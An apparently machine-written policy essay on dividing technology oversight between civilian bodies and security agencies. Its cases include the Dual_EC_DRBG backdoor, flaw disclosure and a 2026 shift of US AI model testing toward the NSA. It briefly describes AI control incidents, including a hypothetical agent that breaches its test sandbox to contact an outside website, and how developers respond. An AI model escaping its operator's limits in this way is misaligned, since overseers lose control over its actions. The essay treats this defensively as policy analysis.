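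The BSI's warning about Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, gave them an example. In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the agency advised people to replace the company's software, and the courts let the warning stand. Documents that journalists later obtained showed that the BSI had consulted the ministry and discussed political as well as technical arguments. The advice may well have been right, but users could not tell how much of it was a technical judgement, which is what they look to the BSI for.

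France created ANSSI in 2009 under the secretariat that coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister. ANSSI protects networks and does not spy. In 2018 an official review defended this separation, partly on the grounds that companies accept help more readily from an agency with no intelligence role. The separation makes coordination harder, so the government set up a forum where ANSSI meets the intelligence services and the military cyber command to deal with serious attacks.

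ANSSI has intrusive powers too. A 2018 law lets it place detection equipment on the networks of telecoms and hosting companies when it learns of certain serious threats, and the telecoms regulator checks how it uses this power. France and Britain have different reporting rules, so it is hard to tell whether French companies share more information with ANSSI than British companies share with GCHQ.

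### Switzerland's move to the defence department

**Switzerland** comes closest to a before-and-after test, because it moved an existing civilian centre into a defence department. The National Cybersecurity Centre had been part of the finance department since 2019. In spring 2022 the Federal Council, the country's government, decided to turn it into a federal office. That December it chose to place the office in the defence department, which already had cybersecurity experts. According to the centre's announcement (NCSC, 2022), the office would remain civilian, and the defence department had to work out how to keep civilian work separate from military tasks. The new office, BACS in its German initials, opened in January 2024.

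Leuthold (2022), in *NCSC*, objected to the move because he thought the government had ignored conflicts of interest. He was head of security at Switch, which runs the Swiss universities' network. The new office would want manufacturers to repair unknown flaws and would want messages to stay encrypted, but the intelligence service might want to exploit the flaws and read the messages. Both would now answer to the same general secretary. Leuthold predicted that companies would cooperate only as much as the law required if they lost trust in the office, and that many staff might leave.

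Reports to the office did not fall. Swissinfo put the 2024 total at almost 63,000, up 13,500 from the year before. In the second half of 2025 the office received 29,006 voluntary reports, about as many as in the same months of 2024, according to BACS's *Halbjahresbericht 2025/II* (2026). But these figures are a weak test of trust. Many of the reports concern fraud and phishing, and their number can rise because there are more attacks. Operators of critical infrastructure have also had to report attacks within 24 hours since April 2025, so the 325 reports in blue News' *325 cyber attacks on critical infrastructures reported* (2026) are little evidence of their willingness to cooperate.

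The benefits of the move are also hard to find. The defence department's own auditors examined it in 2024. Interne Revision VBS's *Integration des NCSC ins VBS* (2025) reports that cooperation with the police, the army and the intelligence service worked well, but that it had worked well before the move too. The office's main tasks had barely changed, and the auditors could not yet tell whether the move had produced the savings and efficiencies the government hoped for.

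The office also gained little money from the move. The Federal Council added 0.8 million francs for administration, but the office's non-staff budget had not risen since 2019. Staff numbers were due to grow from 28 in 2020 to 67 in 2025, so there was no obvious mass departure, although the auditors did not report how many of the original employees had left.

Sharing a minister did not give the office quick access to the army's specialists. If the office needs the army's cyber command during a serious attack, the Federal Council has to approve the deployment, which takes time. The Swiss government asked the defence department to propose simpler arrangements by the end of 2026. The federal police wanted to know who would coordinate the response to a large attack that also affected the federal administration. So far, the Swiss experience gives little support to either the hopes or the fears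 about the move.

### How the NSA damaged trust in a civilian standard

Stronger evidence for Leuthold's concern about trust comes from the United States, where NIST, a civilian body, publishes encryption standards that companies around the world use. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which employs far more cryptographers. In 2006 NIST published several methods for generating the random numbers used to make encryption keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

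The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply a point on such a curve by a whole number, but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to find the number. The generator holds a secret number, s, and repeats two calculations:

- It multiplies P by s and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret, s′.
- It multiplies Q by s′, takes the horizontal coordinate of that result, removes 16 bits and releases the rest as its random output.

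Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take one output and recover the point s′Q by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying this point by d gives s′P, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next secret. A second output shows which guess was right. The person can then predict everything the generator will produce, including encryption keys, while the numbers still look random to almost everyone else.

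Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but NIST left the method in its standard. Dual_EC_DRBG was slow, and developers had little reason to choose it. But the security company RSA made it the default in a popular toolkit, under an NSA contract that Reuters reported was worth $10 million. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product.

In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards. Within days NIST, the US standards body, advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, and it later withdrew the method. Nobody has published d, the secret number that would let its holder predict the method's output, so there is no mathematical proof that the NSA had it. The NSA's research director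 later called the agency's continued support for the method after 2007 regrettable.

A hidden weakness can also help other attackers. In 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, discovered that intruders had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG, presumably with one whose secret number they knew.

NIST lost much of its credibility, although it probably had not known about the weakness. In 2014 a panel of outside experts urged it to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Delegates from allies including Germany, Japan and Israel then resisted two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, and the International Organization for Standardization left both out of its main standard for small devices in 2018. NIST regained some trust by holding an open competition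 for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The competition attracted 82 entries and led to the first published standards in 2024.

The NSA's secret advice has sometimes been good. In the 1970s it helped IBM develop the encryption standard DES. Neither organisation would explain some odd features of the design, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new way to attack ciphers, and found that those features protected DES against it. IBM and the NSA had known about the attack all along. But the agency had also favoured a short key, which eventually made DES easy to break. NIST needs its own experts to judge which advice to take.

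### Whether to disclose a software flaw

When an NSA analyst discovers an unknown flaw in a common program, the government can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. American officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in 2017. It works as follows:

1. The agency that found the flaw sends it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
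2. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, they have seven working days to look for a compromise. If they find none, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency normally tells the manufacturer within another seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the decision each year.

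The board includes the Commerce, Treasury and State departments as well as the Pentagon and the CIA. When deciding whether to disclose a flaw in a product, its members consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. Civilian departments therefore have a say before the government keeps a flaw secret. But some flaws do not go through the usual process because the government obtained them under agreements that forbid disclosure.

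The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A civilian body with more influence over the decision might have pressed for earlier disclosure, though officials could not have known that the tool would leak.

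It is hard to check whether the process has improved since then. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say how serious the others were, or how long it had used the disclosed flaws before revealing them. An unclassified summary for 2023 reported 39 disclosures, including ten flaws that the government had first reviewed in earlier years, but did not include the number of flaws the government kept.

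An AI monitor could face a similar choice if it found a reliable way round a model's safeguards. Civilian testers would want the developer to fix the problem, while an intelligence service might want to exploit it against foreign users of the model.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and grew out of a government taskforce in 2023. It is not a regulator. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and it cannot block a release.

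The institute has had links to the security agencies from the start, and GCHQ's director sat on the taskforce's advisory board. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) lists the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre among the institute's partners. These links let the institute consult people with classified knowledge while remaining in a civilian department.

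The institute publishes research, free software for testing models, and summaries of how models' abilities are changing. It withholds information that might help an attacker, as well as some details of its methods, because developers could otherwise prepare their models for the tests. In a report of May 2024 it identified five models only by colours, so readers could learn that several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but not which ones. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such omissions protect the public, a company's secrets or the institute's access to the next model.

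The government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that a new criminal misuse team would work on the last two in partnership with the Home Office. eWeek contrasted the institute's original aim, to "explore all the risks", with the new statement that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

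Critics of the security label could see the change as confirming their fears. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. However, the UK institute stayed in the same department and continued to study how AI systems might escape human control, a risk that involves no foreign enemy. Under its new name, it did less work on social harms and more on ordinary crime, so the change did not simply focus it on catastrophes.

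### A public risk register and a classified one

The British government also prepares a classified general list of dangers, the National Security Risk Assessment, and bases a public version, the National Risk Register, on it. For each danger, officials describe a reasonable worst case, then score its likelihood and impact on five-point scales. The public register lets hospitals, councils and companies plan for the same events as ministers without seeing the underlying intelligence.

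The amount of detail in the public version is a political choice. The government published the first register in 2008. In 2021 a House of Lords committee complained that the system was too secretive and asked officials to publish unless they had a good reason not to. The 2023 edition covered 89 risks in much more detail and left out only what the government considered too sensitive for security or commercial reasons.

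Publishing the risk register did not prevent a serious mistake about pandemics. The 2017 register suggested that an outbreak of a new infectious disease other than pandemic influenza might kill up to 100 people in Britain. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000. The estimate had been public for over two years before the pandemic began, but few outsiders challenged it, and they could not see all the reasoning in the classified version. In 2024 the public inquiry into COVID-19 found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and relied too heavily on a single influenza scenario. Outsiders need to see the assumptions as well as the estimate, and somebody in government has to be responsible for answering their objections.

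### The Joint Biosecurity Centre

In May 2020 the government announced a Joint Biosecurity Centre to assess the spread of COVID-19. It modelled the centre on the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, where staff from the police, intelligence agencies and government departments pool their information and set the national threat level. The biosecurity centre would pool data on infections in the same way and advise on a COVID alert level from one to five. It belonged to the health department, but its first head was a senior counter-terrorism official. The Institute for Government's *Joint Biosecurity Centre* describes the centre's purpose as giving ministers coordinated advice through the Chief Medical Officer.

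Unlike a terrorist group, a virus cannot react to what analysts publish about it. Yet the centre published little of the analysis behind local restrictions, and some MPs complained. In July 2021 the statistics regulator criticised the lack of published data behind a decision to keep stricter quarantine rules for travellers from France.

The centre closed in October 2021, and the new UK Health Security Agency took over its analysis. The closure does not show that the model failed, and pooling data from many departments may have improved the advice. But the centre was secretive even though it belonged to a civilian department, so a government that borrows a security agency's methods needs to check which methods suit the new problem.

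### When division fails

A civilian monitor cannot do its job if its security partner can veto publication. Even without a formal veto, a monitor that depends on an intelligence agency for tests or data may drop an awkward finding to keep the relationship, or wait months for a reply that never comes. A law could give the agency a deadline for objections, require it to explain them, and let someone outside both organisations decide. The agency could then protect an informant's identity or a test method without suppressing the conclusion, and the monitor could disclose that it had left something out.

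Even a monitor that is free to publish may not know enough to disagree with its partner. NIST was in this position when it accepted Dual_EC_DRBG. A civilian AI monitor would need some staff with clearances to examine the secret tests themselves, because they could not check a one-line verdict from the NSA.

In an emergency, unclear responsibilities could leave each organisation waiting for the other. The Swiss police asked for clarification before a large attack had exposed this gap, which is a good reason to rehearse such an attack. Where testing is voluntary, a developer can also choose to work only with the agency it finds most useful. If it chooses a defence agency that also buys its models, the civilian monitor may have nothing to test or publish.

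The division of work also needs legal protection. Biden divided the work by memorandum, without a vote in Congress, and Trump could end the arrangement the same way. A statute would be harder to undo, though a government that disliked the civilian monitor could still leave its posts empty or appoint a director who never asked to publish anything.

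## What happened when American AI testing moved towards the NSA

In early May 2026 the United States officially still had the divided system that President Biden had ordered. Its main civilian body was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Trump administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute. By mid-June President Trump had scrapped Biden's memorandum and given the NSA's director the central decision in a new, classified testing scheme. White House officials had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

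### CAISI before the order

In May, CAISI had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the government access to major new models before and after release. Those earlier agreements did not provide for public access to the results, so officials could choose what to publish.

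The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations but had not published them all. Some accounts, such as The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), wrongly describe them all as published. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, cites two published evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, both of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A critical report on an American model would have been a better test of CAISI's freedom to publish, because an American government has little reason to suppress a report on the faults of a Chinese one.

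CAISI was already in difficulty before the NSA gained its new role. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. But the testing programme was growing. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, said that the expanded agreements would help CAISI "scale our work in the public interest", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

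### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. It asked developers for about a month of access to their models before release, down from 90 days in the draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

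The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA create a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. They had 60 days to do this, until 1 August.
2. The NSA's director determines how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon.
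3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.
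6. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit.

Suppose a developer wants to give its new model to a group of banks and electricity companies on 1 December and release it to the public in January. It could ask for a decision in October and hand the model over at the beginning of November. If government testers found on 20 November that the model could take control of equipment in electricity substations, they could warn the developer and the electricity companies and ask for a delay, but they could not use the order to stop the release.

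The developer might still find it hard to refuse. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the scheme as "voluntary in form" but with mandatory implications. The government buys AI systems, funds research and controls exports. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

Biden had already involved the NSA in testing, but the AI Safety Institute ran unclassified tests alongside it. Trump's order provides for no unclassified tests. NIST, which houses CAISI, must be consulted about the scheme's design, but is not listed among those the NSA's director consults about the threshold. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

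The order is also unclear about the director's powers. The sentence that gives the director "such a determination" follows one about setting the threshold, so the director may or may not also rule on each model. Budd read the order as letting the director decide when to share results with developers and researchers, but the text provides only for sharing "as appropriate" and does not clearly name who decides what is appropriate.

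### The national security memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced Biden's. It covers AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use, whereas the order of 2 June covers models that companies plan to release to others. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum argued that Biden's version had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

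Trump's new memorandum does not mention CAISI, NIST or the Commerce Department, and the Secretary of Commerce is not among its 15 addressees. The civilian centre could still test models under its own agreements, but it no longer had a presidential instruction to lead the work.

The White House gave the NSA two tasks, both due within 120 days, by 3 October. The NSA and other security agencies had to develop partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the companies' models from theft. These could include sharing intelligence about attackers, helping to vet employees and running test attacks on models to find their weaknesses. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence also had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. White House officials would review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may never be published. It is unclear whether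 the agencies met the deadline.

The memorandum also directs security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". An NSA tester who finds a serious fault might therefore have to tell colleagues to wait for a model the President wants them to have quickly. The memorandum does require the systems to be reliable and controllable, which commanders also have good reason to want. Biden's memorandum had left a similar mission conflict unresolved.

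### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the report, names Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

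The instruction reportedly came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold the details of some tests, but a weaker reason to stop all the reports, since some warned businesses about security flaws in models they might otherwise have used.

Neither the order of 2 June nor the memorandum directs CAISI to stop publishing, and *The Wall Street Journal*'s account, as Gizmodo relayed it, did not attribute the instruction to the NSA. Political officials were able to halt the reports without changing a law or moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, so being in a civilian department did not protect its ability to publish.

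### The framework that the government kept secret

In August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. It also had not said which models the framework was likely to cover or when testing would begin, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly seen a draft and sent joint comments. They asked the government not to interfere when developers compare different versions of a model during development, and the White House agreed. The companies whose models were to be tested therefore helped shape rules that their smaller competitors and outside researchers could not read.

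The framework also reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A practical argument for this is that the government does not need special access to a model that is already public. But the scheme is meant to warn people before a release, and a developer cannot take back an open model once people have copied it. If open models become as good at hacking as the best closed ones, the exclusion will be a serious gap.

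Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He did not say which companies were taking part, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme covers most of the leading developers or only a few.

### The Super Intelligence Force

By late September the administration was leaning towards self-regulation. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls and outside audits. Another law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasts the accord with the government reviews that Trump had ordered in June. On the same day as the signing, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for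 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate the government's AI policy. According to the Hindustan Times, its charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

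The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, but would be later if the charter took effect later. The report must cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force will also look at dangers to the water supply and from biological agents, so it covers much more than the NSA's benchmark. It may consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

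These details come from copies of the charter that *The Wall Street Journal* and Politico obtained. The White House had not released official details of the Force's powers, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. Politico also reported that several influential Republican senators had not known about the plan before Trump announced it.

Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* relays a *Washington Post* story that intelligence agencies had wanted more influence over the testing of advanced models. Clayton's appointment does not prove that they now control AI policy. Two of the Force's three vice chairs run civilian agencies, and the Force coordinates policy and does not test models. Clayton has pointed to financial regulators as examples of how to manage risk. The report should give better evidence of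 his approach, if the White House publishes it.

### What CAISSI still issued

CAISSI still contributed to some public work. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) escapes its operator's control. CAISSI and the NSA's renamed centre worked on the practices together, so they could evidently produce a public document on a sensitive subject.

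The National Law Review explains the main term, "control incident", as one in which the AI itself takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get past the limits its operator set. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks a computer system. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agent's actions count as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. The practices also cover near misses.

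Suppose an agent finds a gap in its isolated test environment during training and contacts an outside website. The developer should shut down that run, pause similar agents, and keep the logs and a copy of the model. It should then repair the controls and check that the repaired controls would have caught the agent, for example by replaying the incident. Before restarting, it should write down what risk remains and who accepted it. It should tell anyone whose systems the agent entered.

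After making any reports that the law requires, the developer can voluntarily send information about the incident to CAISSI and the NSA. This resembles Ortega's proposal for reporting AI incidents, but without a legal duty to report or a 24-hour deadline. A developer that fears embarrassment could choose not to report, and officials might never learn of the incident.

On 28 October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. They cover "dual-use" knowledge, which can help somebody make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might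 be dangerous. The partnership dates from February 2025, so the release does not show that officials had changed their minds about publication. Scale sells testing services to governments, so it has a commercial reason to advertise the benchmark.

Neither release replaced the assessments that CAISI used to publish under its own name. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. According to a Spanish version of the report carried by N+, a Mexican news outlet, Fall had resigned after a few months and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials said that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought a closer connection to the President might bring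 the small centre more attention and perhaps more money.

### Which parts of a test need to be secret

The best argument for a classified benchmark is that a published one would show adversaries what the government can detect. If one test required a model to break into a network through an obscure flaw in a common router, a foreign intelligence service that read the test would learn that the NSA knew about the flaw. The service might also notice which methods of attack the benchmark left out, and use those.

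Developers could also prepare their models for published questions, as Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, pointed out about DualChem. Scale keeps the DualChem questions private but has published the overall results and a description of what the benchmark measures. A government could do the same with many of its tests. Secrecy is most needed when the test itself contains classified knowledge, as it might in the case of the router.

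Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classification can protect the tests but objects that the order goes much further. Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, points out that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. Researchers and small companies cannot learn where the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently. Without security clearances, even a developer's own engineers may not know why their model crossed the threshold. She contrasts this with drug approvals and car safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria.

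Congress can hold hearings and commission audits without the President's permission, so the order does not remove all oversight. But legislators need to know enough to ask the right questions. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would decide whether a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

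Hickok has a similar worry about customers abroad. She expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. This is plausible, especially after the agency's part in the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, but the scheme is too new to have produced much evidence. Foreign governments can also test many American models themselves once they are on sale.

Secret tests are also harder to correct. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result. If an agent books the right flight but makes a serious mistake while doing so, such a test still records a success. Outside researchers can point out such a flaw in a published method, but only someone with a clearance could notice it in a classified benchmark.

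### Proposals to improve the scheme

In June Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, praising the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and asking them to let CAISI work alongside it. He also asked that CAISI be free to publish its research "to the extent possible", because developers and outside testers learn from it. This is close to the divided model, and it came from a Republican who supported the order's aims. But he did not say who should decide how much CAISI could publish, a decision the White House had just taken away from CAISI.

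The Congressional Research Service found gaps in the order that would remain even if the government published everything. It does not define a covered frontier model, relies on existing funding and leaves unclear who should do some of the technical work. Developers can decline to participate, and 30 days may be too short to find a serious danger. Government systems that held details of many companies' models could also attract thieves. Congress could require some tests, but that alone would not determine who sees the results.

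The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and specialists, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

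Outside assessment could improve the quality of the tests without revealing secrets. However, the research centres that the federation suggests work under contract to the Pentagon. They would be independent of the companies but much less so of the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the public might still learn nothing from their assessments. An outside assessor would also need time, and the review lasts only 30 days.

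The federation's second proposal is easier to adopt. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. At present, a hospital group that is refused early access to a powerful model has no published standard it can use to challenge the decision, while a competitor might get months to repair its systems. Publishing the criteria would not reveal how the NSA tests a model.

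### Who controls publication

Supporters of a civilian monitor could say the case confirms their fears, since the reports stopped within days of an order that gave the NSA a larger role. Supporters of embedding can reply that White House officials stopped the reports, and could have given the same instruction to any agency under the President. The second argument is stronger on the published evidence.

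The NSA's new role may still have made the halt easier to justify. Officials reportedly tied the halt to carrying out a national security order, and secrecy is harder to object to when the subject is cyberattacks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil-liberties organisation, similarly told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael for the Super Intelligence Force presented the safety of AI models as a security matter that calls for secrecy.

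The effect of the NSA's role can't be separated from the politics of the time. The White House had removed Burns, and the Commerce Department had taken down its web page, before Trump signed the order. By the autumn he was praising self-regulation, which gives government testers less to do whichever agency employs them. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and the administration's contradictory views on regulation have weakened trust in its oversight. A different president might have given the NSA the same tests and let CAISI keep publishing.

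Outsiders also cannot judge whether the NSA is better at testing than CAISI was. The NSA may have found dangers that civilian testers would have missed, and persuaded developers to fix them before release. It may also have tested very few models. The government could publish how many models it has reviewed, how many crossed the threshold and how often developers made changes as a result. This would give outsiders some idea of the NSA's performance without exposing its methods. The government already publishes a count of the software flaws it discloses to manufacturers.

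## Whether defence budgets give monitoring lasting money

A monitor that is free to publish still needs money every year, and supporters of embedding think a defence budget is the safest source. Catastrophes are rare, so a civilian ministry that has to save money may cut monitoring before it cuts a service that voters use. A defence budget is so large that a small monitoring team would attract little notice, and few politicians like to vote against defence.

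Defence has broad political support in Congress. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act for 65 years in a row, according to Goss in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*, and the latest one passed by 312 votes to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate. A $10 million monitoring team would take roughly a thousandth of one percent of the about $900 billion it authorised. But an authorisation act sets policy and recommended spending levels, and Congress provides the actual money in separate bills. Support for defence as a whole also does not protect every small team within it.

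### Three kinds of funding

A **dedicated budget line** is money that legislators set aside for a named programme. To cut it, a president has to propose a smaller figure and persuade Congress to agree, or legislators have to remove it themselves. Either way, the programme's supporters can see the cut coming, but they can still lose, even in a defence budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Congress gave a planned military weather satellite no money for 2012 and that the Air Force stopped work on it.

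A monitor may instead be funded from a **share of an existing programme**. The programme's managers can then move the monitor's staff or switch off its data without asking for a vote, and the monitor may disappear when the programme ends. American defence managers have considerable freedom to make such changes. In the 2026 defence spending bill, the Senate and House Appropriations Committees identified weapons and research programmes item by item, but treated each account for day-to-day operations as a single unit. Other rules limit large transfers within those accounts, but a team that costs a few million dollars could easily fall below the limits.

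An **unfunded duty** is a task that a law or order gives an agency without money to do it. Officials can move their staff to other work without cutting any budget. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified testing of AI models, is an example. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", a phrase presidents routinely put in their orders because only Congress can provide new money. But the order also told the Treasury to lead a new clearinghouse for information on AI-related security flaws, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for 2027. If the clearinghouse needs twenty analysts, they may have to come from other Treasury work.

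The NSA can probably fund its part of the order more easily, because the clearinghouse would need only a small part of its budget. But that budget is classified, so if the agency quietly moved its AI testers to another project, the banks and power companies that rely on their warnings might not find out until the warnings stopped.

### Seismographs for a nuclear test ban

The best precedent for paying for monitoring with defence money is a network of earthquake stations. In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and American officials needed to know whether seismologists could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Seismologists were poorly equipped to answer because, according to the National Academies, most of the world's observatories lacked properly calibrated instruments with a uniform response. If stations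 in Bolivia and Japan recorded the same event differently, a seismologist could not easily tell whether the difference came from the ground or from the instruments.

A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended putting standard seismographs with accurate clocks at 100 to 200 existing stations. The Pentagon took up the idea in Project Vela Uniform, a research programme on detecting underground tests. The programme increased American spending on seismology many times over. A civilian agency, the Coast and Geodetic Survey, installed the instruments. At its peak in the early 1970s the network had about 115 stations across most of the non-communist world, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*.

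Stations sent their paper records to the United States for copying, and scientists anywhere could order the copies. USGS's *World Data Center for Seismology, Denver* lists records from the network going back to 1961. The records helped researchers locate many more earthquakes and see that most occurred in narrow belts around the globe, which became important evidence for plate tectonics.

Sharing the seismic network's records openly did the Pentagon little harm. Its planners wanted the network for basic research and did not intend it to watch for nuclear tests, so an earthquake record from Bolivia revealed nothing about American intelligence. Pentagon funding alone would not give an AI monitor that ran classified tests the same freedom to publish.

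The funding also did not last as long as the science. In the late 1960s the Pentagon stopped supporting the network's upkeep and left it to civilian agencies, which had no comparable budget. A later National Academies report described American support for global seismograph networks as fragmented, with no stable federal programme and no long-term funding plan. It warned that seismologists would be "blind" without the instruments.

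The network's civilian successor became larger. The US Geological Survey says that it and a consortium of more than 90 universities planned 128 digital stations in over 80 countries, and let users around the world retrieve the data by computer. According to the Seismological Society of America, the Pentagon kept funding research into detecting explosions until 1994, when it passed the responsibility to the Energy Department. The Pentagon therefore spent more than thirty years funding research it needed, but funded the open network for less than ten.

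### The weather-satellite notice of 2025

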